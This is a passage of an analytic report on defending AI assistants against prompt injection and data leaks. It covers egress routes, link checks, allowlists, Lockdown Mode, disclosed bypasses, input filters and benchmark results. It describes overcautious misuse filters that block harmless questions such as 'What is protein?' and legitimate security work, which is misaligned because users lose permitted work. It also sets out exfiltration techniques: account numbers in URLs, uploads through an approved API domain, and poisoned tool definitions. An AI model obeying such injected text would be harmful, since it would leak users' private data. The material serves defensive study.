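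For most users, the evidence favours checking writes automatically over asking the user to confirm each one. But where an administrator can remove the tool or restrict its recipients, the evidence doesn't favour relying on the automatic check alone, because those controls don't require judging what the user meant.

### A confirmation that changed connectors

Even when a user checks an action carefully before approving it, the system may carry it out differently. On 5 November 2026, a developer posting as AldiPower reported in *Security* (2026) that ChatGPT had begun an action through one connector and continued it through another without telling the user.

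The developer had enabled two connectors to the same MCP server in one account, a custom one and the published app from the directory. Each had its own OAuth client, so they appeared to the server as two separate programs acting for one user. When the developer asked for an action that needed confirmation, the first connector's interface produced a one-time code. ChatGPT then sent that code in a follow-up call through the other connector.

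This is a single report, and few people other than developers would connect the same server twice. The code also went back to the server that had issued it, so it wasn't leaked to a third party. Even so, the four questions might not expose the problem, because each could get a satisfactory answer. The user was the same, both connectors had access, the tools were available, and the user could have confirmed the action. None of those answers establishes that the confirmation was meant for the connector that used it.

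The gap would matter more if the two connectors had different permissions. Suppose a user lets the test connector change only sample invoices, while the published connector can change real ones. A confirmation meant for the test connector could then authorize a change to a real invoice.

The developer can close this gap on the server by recording which OAuth client received the code and rejecting it from any other client. A platform provider can protect every plugin by tying each confirmation to one connector, one tool and one set of inputs, and asking the user again if any of them changes. Users would occasionally see a second prompt when the model switched connectors for a harmless reason.

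## Restrictions on where data can be sent

Tying a confirmation to one connector protects tool calls, but private data can also leave an assistant without a confirmation or a tool call, for example through an image in the displayed answer. Egress is data leaving a system over the network. Egress control is any rule, enforced by software outside the model, that limits which addresses the assistant can contact or what its requests can carry. Like a parameter constraint, it doesn't depend on detecting the injection.

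Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Restricting where data can be sent, known as egress control, mainly reduces the damage. A paragraph written by a stranger may still fool the model into trying to send them a user's bank details, but egress control blocks the transfer.

### Six routes out

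| Route | How the bank details could leave | Can the platform provider block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Links and images in an answer | The app loads an image whose address contains the account number | Yes, in its own apps |
| Web browsing | The model opens a page whose address contains the number | Yes |
| Code in the provider's sandbox | A script uploads the number | Yes |
| Plugin interface code | The notes plugin's interface sends the number to another site | Mostly, but not inside embedded pages |
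| The tool call | The model writes the number into `create_note` or `send_mail` | Yes, by stopping the call |
| The developer's server | The server copies the number to somebody else | No |

Some people use assistants through Slack or Telegram instead of the provider's own apps. These messaging apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor points out that fetching the preview sends the same kind of network request as a click. Any data in the link is therefore sent to the link's server as soon as the answer appears. Because the messaging app makes that request, the assistant's provider can only try to keep the link out of the answer.

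Reading the assistant's answers is a poor way to detect leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack on an assistant that automatically previewed web addresses. The attack caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while the visible reply stayed harmless. Checks on the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. The attacks were visible in the network traffic, with no false positives in the control runs. These rates come from one experimental system and don't predict how often ChatGPT or Claude would leak.

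Network rules are weakest against tool calls. Every `send_mail` call goes to the mail plugin's user-approved server, whether the message is for a supplier or a stranger. A filter that checks only the network destination can't tell these messages apart, so the provider has to read the call's inputs, as it does when it enforces a limit on email recipients. Once the call arrives, the plugin developer's server can send the data anywhere.

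### Checking links

If the model opened this address, the stranger would receive an account number, even if no such image existed:

```
https://invoice-check.example/logo.png?account=40718823
```

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why permitting only well-known sites isn't a sufficient defence. Many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a link to an approved site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings about harmless sites that people learn to click through the warnings.

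OpenAI checks the exact address instead:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, the platform looks for it in that record.
3. If the exact address is there, the fetch goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, the platform either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

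An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain anything private from the user's conversation. The supplier's home page would pass the check, but the address with the account number would fail because it wouldn't be in the record. A public page can pass and still contain hostile instructions. OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and also uses it in its Atlas browser and in deep research.

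According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, Claude's web-fetching tool can open only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. It could previously also follow links in pages it had already fetched, but the researcher Ayush Paul showed that this exception could leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, had removed the exception by mid-July 2026.

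The security blog Embrace The Red reported data leaks through images to OpenAI in early 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a first link check that December, left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps for a time, and strengthened it around August 2025. The post describes the present version as a significant improvement, though small amounts of information can still leak through it. It also warns of a risk that an OpenAI team will build a new feature without the check, as the omission from the Mac and iPhone apps suggests could happen.

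Cached browsing is a stricter alternative. The model reads a stored copy of a page, and the live site receives no request. Any data an attacker manages to have included in the page's address therefore never reaches their server logs. However, the copy may be out of date, and many pages have no stored copy.

### Plugin interfaces and the pages inside them

A content security policy (CSP) tells a browser which addresses a web page may contact. The browser refuses requests to any others. For the notes plugin's interface, a simplified policy might look like this:

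```
connectDomains:   https://api.notes.example
resourceDomains:  https://images.notes.example
frameDomains:     https://editor.notes.example
```

By default, a plugin's interface in ChatGPT can contact only the MCP server addresses that the developer has declared. Separate lines of the declaration cover exchanges of data, files such as images, and other web pages that may be displayed within the interface. OpenAI reviews requests for wider access, logs that access and can revoke it.

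OpenAI states that the interface's lists don't restrict requests made inside an embedded page. The interface's policy controls which pages it can embed, but each embedded page then follows its own policy. Suppose the notes plugin embeds its ordinary web editor, and the editor's policy permits connections to an advertising company. The browser would block a request to that company from the plugin's interface but allow the same request from the editor.

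OpenAI turns off the embedding of web pages in plugins by default. Developers who want it must list the specific addresses and justify them for review. A plugin can embed pages from its MCP server's own domain, which lets developers reuse an editor they have already built. ChatGPT's restrictions don't apply inside embedded pages, but a dishonest developer gains little from this because their server already receives the plugin's data. The greater danger is an honest developer's editor that contains an outside company's tracking code, because users may type private information into the editor, assuming the restrictions still apply.

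Providers also use CSPs to protect the assistant's own answers. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft used one to stop data leaking through images in Bing Chat in May 2023, months before OpenAI's first link check. Zenity Labs says Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini use CSPs, while ChatGPT checks individual links. A CSP is simpler to enforce than a link check because the browser only compares an address with a fixed list. But it can't distinguish a harmless address from a dangerous one on the same permitted site, and a check on the exact address often can.

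### Code sandboxes and allowlists

Assistants also write and run code, for example to add up the six invoices. A sandbox without internet access prevents that code from uploading anything, but it also blocks downloads, so many products allow a short list of destinations. In Claude Code, a proxy (a program that relays network requests) runs outside the sandbox and permits only approved domains, according to Anthropic. Because the proxy is outside, code in the sandbox can't simply edit the list.

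The settings differ between products, even within one company. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes where administrators can find several of these settings. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* covers Claude Code sessions that run on Anthropic's machines. The security vendor Pluto Security examined Cowork. GitHub's *Network Permissions* covers automated coding workflows on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

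| Product | Network limit | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chat, when running code | Domain allowlist | Administrator | PromptArmor |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Approved domains, with a prompt for new ones | User, unless an administrator allows only managed domains | Anthropic |
| Claude Code in the cloud | By default, software package sites and other listed domains | User, or an owner for shared environments | Anthropic |
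| Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans | A short list of domains | Administrator | Pluto Security |
| Codex in the cloud | Domain allowlist when internet access is on | Whoever configures the environment | PromptArmor |
| GitHub's agent workflows | By default, basic infrastructure domains | The workflow's author | GitHub |

GitHub applies the same network rules whether the workflow runs on Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini. It can do this because the rules act on network requests and don't depend on the model.

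A domain allowlist restricts only the traffic that is checked against it. Pluto Security found that Cowork's web search bypassed the product's network controls. According to PromptArmor, administrators have been able since 29 May 2026 to apply the allowlist to the sites that Cowork fetches when it processes search results. An administrator who had set a strict allowlist before then could easily have assumed that it already covered those sites.

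Codex's settings also let developers limit the types of request that code can make, for example by allowing it to fetch pages but not submit forms. This helps prevent uploads, but the code can still leak data by including it in the address of a page it fetches.

Allowlists break legitimate work most often when nobody can predict the destination. Anthropic warns that some full-text downloads in Claude's literature search will fail on networks that allow only listed hosts, because open-access articles can be on almost any site. Anthropic's filter for code sorts permitted domains into groups by purpose. By default, members can add their own domains and turn off every group except the one for software packages. This makes the filter easier to work with, but an employee under time pressure may add a site without checking it.

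### Why a shared domain is a weak boundary

An allowlist usually checks the name of a site, not whose account on the site receives the data. A company might allow the service where it stores its invoices, and the stranger might have an account there too:

```
Rule: allow *.cloudstore.example

ourfirm.cloudstore.example     allowed
stranger.cloudstore.example    allowed
```

An allowlist entry of `*.cloudstore.example` permits every name that ends in `.cloudstore.example`, including a stranger's. Listing only `ourfirm.cloudstore.example` would block the stranger's address. That works when each customer has a separate web address, but many services use one address for all their customers.

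PromptArmor gives several examples of domains that companies commonly allow. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, a public library of software, and anyone can publish files on GitHub. The Google Docs domain also hosts forms, which anyone can create to collect data. Companies have good reasons to allow these sites, and blocking them would stop some developers from installing ordinary software.

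Data can leak even through the provider's own domain. InfoQ (2026) describes a malicious file that caused Claude in Cowork to upload a user's workspace files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to `api.anthropic.com`, an approved destination, so the domain check allowed it. Anthropic then placed a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the credential issued for that session, so an attacker's credential no longer works there.

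Checking the account as well as the domain is the better remedy where the provider can do it. Anthropic could do it easily because it runs the service and issues the credentials. For an outside service, the filter would need rules for how that service identifies accounts, and somebody would have to update them whenever the service changed.

OpenAI's domain restriction setting lets Enterprise and Edu administrators limit an app's external calls to approved domains. As of June 2026, it covered twelve apps: Slack, GitHub, three from Microsoft and seven from Google. OpenAI presents it as protection against unapproved outside destinations, but it may not separate a company's files from a stranger's on the same service. A constraint on the tool's inputs, such as who may receive a shared file, is more precise for that purpose.

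A domain list is still worth having. It blocks the attacker's own server, which is the simplest destination, and forces the attacker to find an allowed service that they can also reach. The list should be short, with each entry as narrow as the work allows.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes or narrows several routes. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

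OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the current version turns off or limits:

- Browsing uses only cached pages, so search results may be missing or stale.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and may not retrieve them from the web. Users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks for the user, are off.
- Users can't give network access to code generated in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code.
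- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, although it can work on files that the user uploads.

The mode doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the use of conversations for training. Nor does it affect network access in Codex.

Plugins work differently in personal and managed accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports that in June, personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts in Lockdown Mode could use only synced data, which OpenAI had already copied into an index. The mode blocked all write actions and live access to connected services. Users also couldn't combine it with Developer Mode, the setting for connecting custom plugins.

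OpenAI's current description is less absolute. The mode now blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". This wording could allow some live plugins, but it doesn't specify which ones. Someone who relies on the mode to keep a mailbox disconnected should test it rather than assume that the June rule still holds.

In a managed workspace, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If another role grants something that this role restricts, the restriction applies. The role doesn't switch off every plugin automatically, so the administrator has to decide which plugins and actions its members need.

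OpenAI advises against enabling any action from an untrusted plugin, or any write action whose result an attacker could see. It recommends caution with reads from trusted plugins and with writes that only trusted people can see. In the invoice example, an administrator who trusted the mail plugin's developer could enable `search_mail` and `read_mail` but should leave `send_mail` off, because it can send mail to anyone. `create_note` might be acceptable if the notebook is private and the administrator trusts the notes plugin's developer.

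OpenAI has become more cautious about indexed data. In June it described synced connectors as lower risk because searching them doesn't trigger a live network request. It now classes administrator-managed indexed sources as medium risk because they can still expose sensitive information. The index can't send data to an outsider itself, but data retrieved from it can be sent out by another route.

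OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep hostile instructions out of the conversation. A cached page or an uploaded file can still contain them, and they can still make an answer wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, and lists enabled plugins, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

At launch, OpenAI described the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that software applies them the same way every time, regardless of the model's output. Software can reliably turn off a feature such as agent mode, but the restrictions still aren't guaranteed to stop every leak, because somebody first has to identify every feature that could send data out.

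In June, Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attacker. That seems right, and OpenAI had conceded in February that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some network risks. For this reason, it labels certain features "Elevated Risk", including network access in Codex, and plans to remove each label once it judges the safeguards good enough. But because Willison's inference is about determined attackers, it doesn't imply that an ordinary user is likely to lose data.

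OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, has said that losing some functionality in this mode is worthwhile for people at elevated risk. The loss may be small for a lawyer who reviews confidential contracts from uploaded files, but a travel agent who needs live prices all day would lose much of the reason for using the assistant. OpenAI's descriptions of the mode don't include measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many ordinary tasks it breaks, so a company has to try the mode on its own work to judge the trade-off.

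Users with personal and self-serve Business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it easier to keep it on the rest of the time. But if someone reads private mail in a chat and then turns the mode off there to run a live search, this restores the routes for sending data out while the private text is still in the model's context. Running the search in a new chat would be safer.

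### Four disclosed failures

Researchers have found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, and four cases that OpenAI has since fixed show which assumptions failed:

- **Connectors.** ChatGPT's connectors relied on the assumption that text in a connected account couldn't start a transmission without the user's consent, until OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.
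- **Name lookups.** The assumption that an isolated environment couldn't send data out directly, described by The Hacker News (2026), failed because of the lookups that translate site names into network addresses, and OpenAI repaired the leak on 20 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*.
- **A shared package service.** TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covers a flaw reported in September 2026, in which sandboxes assumed to be isolated from each other shared an internal service, a path that OpenAI had closed by the time of the report.
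- **Lockdown Mode.** The assumption that the mode's network limits covered every way out failed because another feature of the application provided a path around them, which OpenAI closed on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

The security company Check Point found the last three. In each, the data took a route the restrictions didn't cover. This is a good argument for blocking all traffic at the edge of the system and opening only the routes the product needs, instead of restricting one feature at a time. A new feature would then have no network access until someone granted it.

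Blocking by default wouldn't have been enough for the package service, because OpenAI had deliberately made it reachable so that sandboxes could install software without direct internet access. Its weakness was similar to that of a shared domain, since it served many customers and let data pass between them. Providers therefore need to examine what each permitted service can do, including internal ones.

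All four were researchers' findings, so they don't show how often criminals succeed. Egress control still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find an overlooked route instead of loading any image. But the findings make it unwise for a company to rely on a mode like Lockdown to protect data it would otherwise have kept out of ChatGPT.

### What the restrictions do to the invoice task

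The table assumes that the stranger's email has already persuaded the model to send out the bank details.

| Restriction | Leak it would stop | Legitimate work it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's check on exact addresses | An image or page address containing the account number | Automatically opening a supplier's payment page, if its address is unique to one invoice |
| Claude's limit on which addresses it can fetch | A page address built by the model | Following a link in an invoice email, unless the user pastes it into the chat |
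| Cached browsing | A live request to the stranger's site | Checking today's exchange rate for a foreign invoice |
| No web images in answers | An image address containing the account number | Showing a photo of the product on the invoice |
| Code sandbox without internet access | An upload by a script | Installing software to read an unusual invoice format |
| Domain allowlist for code | An upload to the stranger's own site | Downloading a price list from a new supplier |
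| CSP for the notes plugin's interface | A request from the interface to an unapproved site | Displaying a chart from another company's website |
| No live access to plugins | A `send_mail` or `create_note` call | The search for unpaid invoices, unless the mailbox is synced |

Most of these restrictions barely affect a plain summary. The assistant needs to search the mailbox and read six messages, but it doesn't need to browse, show images or run code with internet access, so a provider could block those routes for this task without the user noticing. Blocking live access to plugins, however, would stop the task. The user could upload the invoices by hand, but would have to find them first.

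Restricting destinations becomes more inconvenient when the user asks the assistant to deal with the invoices, because the assistant may then need a supplier's payment page, a current exchange rate and an email to query the 40 boxes of paper. The provider could allow only the exchange-rate site, show the payment link for the user to open, and leave the email to the controls on `send_mail`. Opening all the routes for the whole conversation would be convenient but unnecessary.

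Even if the platform blocks every route by which data could leave, a stranger's email could make the model put the wrong bank account for a supplier in its summary. The user might then pay the stranger instead of the supplier, although no private data had left the assistant.

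## Filters on plugin inputs and outputs

To keep a false account number out of a summary, the platform provider would have to catch the stranger's text on its way to the model, or the wrong number on its way to the user. A filter is software that inspects text passing through the provider's systems and then passes it on, changes it or stops it. A provider can put filters at four points:

- **Tool definitions, before they enter the context.** A filter here looks for hidden instructions, such as a line in the description of `create_note` that asks for the full text of any email about payments.
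- **Tool results, before the model reads them.** The stranger's email arrives here, as a result of `read_mail`.
- **Arguments, before the platform sends a call.** Arguments are the values the model fills in. In the attack, they include the stranger's address and the user's bank details.
- **The final answer, before the user sees it.** A filter here can remove a password the model has copied from a message. Link checks also work at this point.

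Many products don't check tool definitions before passing them to the model. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into tool definitions and tested them on seven MCP clients. Five of the seven passed the definitions to the model without checking their text. All but one client ran the same Claude model, so most of the differences between clients came from the software around it. Some clients showed the user every argument before a call, but long values ran off the edge of the window, and the researchers hid stolen credentials where a user had to scroll sideways to see them.

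Tool definitions are also the easiest text to filter, because a provider can check each version once. Claude's directory had about 7,500 tools when PromptArmor assessed it, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would send reviewers about 75 harmless definitions. Tool results are much harder to filter, since new ones arrive with every request.

### Exact checks and classifiers

An exact check applies a fixed rule. It might test whether an input has the right format, is under a length limit, or contains a known pattern, such as the opening characters of a cloud service's access key. OpenAI's parameter constraints are exact checks on arguments, and Anthropic's cap on the size of a tool result is an exact check on results. These checks take almost no time and always treat the same text the same way.

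The rule itself can still be a bad one. Suppose a company tries to keep bank details out of outgoing mail:

```
Rule: stop any message with eight digits in a row

"Account 40718823"        stopped
"Account 4071 8823"       allowed, because of the space
"Invoice no. 20261104"    stopped, though harmless
```

Removing spaces before the check would fix the second case but make the third kind of error more common. Exact checks work best on secrets with a distinctive form. Access keys often have a fixed prefix and length that ordinary text rarely matches, but account numbers look like many other numbers.

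A classifier, usually a model much smaller than the assistant, estimates how likely a text is to be malicious or sensitive. The provider chooses a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Unlike an exact check, a classifier can recognize an attack in wording that nobody has listed, but its errors are harder to predict.

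Some filters combine exact checks with a model's judgment. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to judge Claude's tool calls, and gives it the result of a factual check on whether a code repository is public or private. The classifier also has a category of "hard denies", including sending secrets outside the company, which it is designed never to approve. These are less exact than a fixed rule because the classifier still has to recognize that a call belongs in the category.

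### Training a model to rank instructions

Besides filtering text, OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from OpenAI and the developer outrank text from users and documents. The training material includes many invented attacks, some disguised or placed inside believable documents. In a typical exercise, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the mailbox, and the model should only summarize the email.

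An external filter can remove a hostile paragraph before the assistant reads it, which training the assistant cannot do. The provider can also adjust the filter's threshold, or replace the filter, without retraining the assistant. However, many filters receive only a single tool result, while the assistant also has the user's request. That request matters because "Forward this to accounts" might be an attack in one conversation and the purpose of the task in another.

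Combining a filter with the model's own resistance to attacks helps most when the two fail on different attacks. If a filter missed 20% of attacks and the model without a filter obeyed 5%, 1% would succeed against both, provided the failures were unrelated. In practice the failures probably overlap, because an attack that reads like ordinary business mail is harder for both to recognize.

Neither defence helps much if the stranger gives no instruction. For example, an email that falsely announces a supplier's new bank account is ordinary invoice fraud, and an accurate summary would repeat the false claim.

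### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider screens one million tool results a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. It catches 99 attacks, but 1% of the other 999,900 results is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The second column below repeats the calculation for a filter that makes a tenth as many false alarms.

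| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 99 | 99 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless results flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 9% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Better detection would hardly raise the share of real alarms, because the filter misses only one attack.

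The number of attacks here is invented, and the true proportion will vary between sources of text, so a provider could screen only the riskiest sources. If all 100 attacks came in the 100,000 results that contain mail from unknown senders, screening only those results would produce about 1,000 false alarms, the same improvement as the better filter gives. But it would miss an attack sent from a real supplier's hijacked mailbox.

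A false alarm also becomes more likely as a task produces more results. The invoice summary needs one search and six reads, so it produces seven results. At a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that the filter flags at least one harmless result is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, if the errors are independent. A user who ran the task every working day would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

### What to do with an alarm

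How much a false alarm costs depends on what the platform does next.

**Blocking** drops the whole result. If the filter wrongly blocks one of the six messages, the summary leaves out an invoice, and the user may pay it late unless the assistant mentions that a message is missing.

**Redacting** removes only the suspicious passage. The user would still see the amount due in the stranger's email, but not the paragraph about bank details. But the filter has to locate the passage, and deleting one line from a contract or a program can change what the rest does.

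**Warning** leaves the text in place and adds a note for the model. Anthropic's filter on tool results in Claude Code works this way. A mistaken warning does little harm, because the model can still read the invoice and continue its task. But a real attack also reaches the model, so protection depends on how the model responds to the note.

**Asking** leaves the decision to the user. When Claude operates a computer through screenshots, Anthropic runs classifiers that steer it to ask for confirmation if a screenshot seems to contain an injection. Customers can opt out. The first filter in the table would show users about a hundred false alarms for every real one, which would probably cause prompt fatigue.

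A provider can use a low threshold for warnings and a much higher one for blocking. It can also send doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate check. According to Claude Almanac, the fast first stage of auto mode's classifier wrongly flags about 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cuts this to 0.4%.

### What the laboratories report

The most detailed published results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a benchmark of 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. It collected the attacks in public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on several models. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

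Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. For tool use, the category closest to plugins, it scored 0.0% for fifteen attempts. The best model from another company scored 9.2% overall, and most scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt injection filters, so these results mainly reflect training.

The scores depend heavily on which attacks are in the benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced figures in July that put the risk of a successful attack within fifteen attempts at 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Anthropic's report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5 scored 4.8%. Claude would still lead other companies' models after a change of that size, but a difference of one or two points between models means little.

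Other laboratories have published less. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI had published one injection score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of connectors against known attacks, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.x.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows what filters add on top of training. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same browser tools through MCP. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model that was not in the test.

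| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded without the automatic checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The checks made a large difference for Codex. For Claude, so few attacks worked without them that the test could barely measure an improvement. Even zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and ten runs of one scenario are not independent. OpenAI has updated its checks since the test.

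Filters on arguments have done worse in other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

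*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested the classifier on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, the classifier missed a significantly higher share of dangerous ones than the 17% Anthropic reported, particularly because it did not check some file edits. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* says Anthropic measured a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic tasks. The classifier appears to do better on clear theft than on vague requests.

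### An independent test of detectors

Companies that build their own assistants often add a ready-made detector to screen tool results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen of these detectors on simulated tasks from AgentDojo, which covers work such as email, travel and banking, and τ-bench, which covers customer service.

Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present, so every result was known to be harmless. This gave 339 results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as malicious. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results. The last column uses BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks placed in emails, tables and code answers.

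| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the normal threshold | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
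| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which would interrupt most harmless user tasks in a setting like AgentDojo. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a result that contained only the message "Password updated."

Liu traced the difference to training data. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand complete BIPIA examples. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks that used those 53 texts and 56% of the rest. Liu found no benchmark attack texts in Horizon-Labs' training data, but that data did include structured tool results with planted instructions, and Horizon-Labs led on both sets of agent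 tasks.

Liu also asked two general-purpose language models whether each result was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the agent tasks, fewer than the best specialized detectors. Almost every approach except PIGuard did badly on BIPIA attacks that gave the assistant an unrelated task, and most caught at most 20% of them.

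Despite the zeros in the table, a detector that flags none of 339 harmless results could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.9%. At a million harmless results a day, that would mean almost 9,000 false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless results in τ-bench. Liu's tasks are also simulated, and the study excluded commercial detectors that only their vendors can run, so it doesn't measure the filters inside ChatGPT or Claude.

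### Attackers who adapt

Tests in which attackers adjust to a defence have generally found much higher success rates than scores on fixed benchmarks suggest.

Defenders reply that a filter is one layer among several and is useful if it makes attacks take more effort. Anthropic's own stress test partly supports this. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Against Fable 5.1, 56.9% of attempts succeeded without filters on tool results and 12.8% with them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would need about eight tries on average instead of two.

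However, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the filters on, compared with 38 without. Anthropic points out that real attackers can't practise on the exact task and that each attempt risks detection. That objection is fair when an attacker carefully targets one company, but weaker when an attacker sends the same email to thousands of mailboxes and needs only a few to work.

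Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempted injections had failed. He accepted that training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right. A good filter is a reason to let an assistant read strangers' mail, but before letting it send payments unsupervised, a provider needs limits that hold even when nobody detects the attack.

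### Broken work and blocked research

Filters can slow an assistant down. A filter on tool results must finish before the model can safely read them, and a filter on the final answer must hold back text that the assistant would otherwise display as it writes. A language model used as a judge, as in Liu's test, must run once for every result. Auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on several plans for those tokens.

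Technical documents cause many of the false alarms, because they are full of commands. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a combination of defences that wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly for this reason. Formatting also causes false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the introductory files of software projects in Liu's sample, but only 5.6% after Liu removed links, badges and table code. Providers can easily remove this formatting before filtering, as long as the assistant still receives the original text.

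It is hard to tell from blocking rates alone whether a filter is interrupting legitimate work. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions in auto mode included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 checked calls would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken block even if every call was safe. The company would have to examine the blocked actions to know whether they were blocked by mistake.

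Injection filters are a problem for security researchers, whose ordinary material resembles an attack. A team that collects suspicious emails would want the assistant to read the paragraphs that the filter removes. Providers also run separate misuse filters, meant to detect requests for help with hacking or biological weapons. In Claude Fable, these filters block penetration testing (specialists trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and pass the request to an older model.

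These misuse filters have flagged harmless questions. In June 2026, Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By November, Anthropic had recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Researchers can apply for verified access to a version with fewer restrictions, which helps established teams more than a student working alone.

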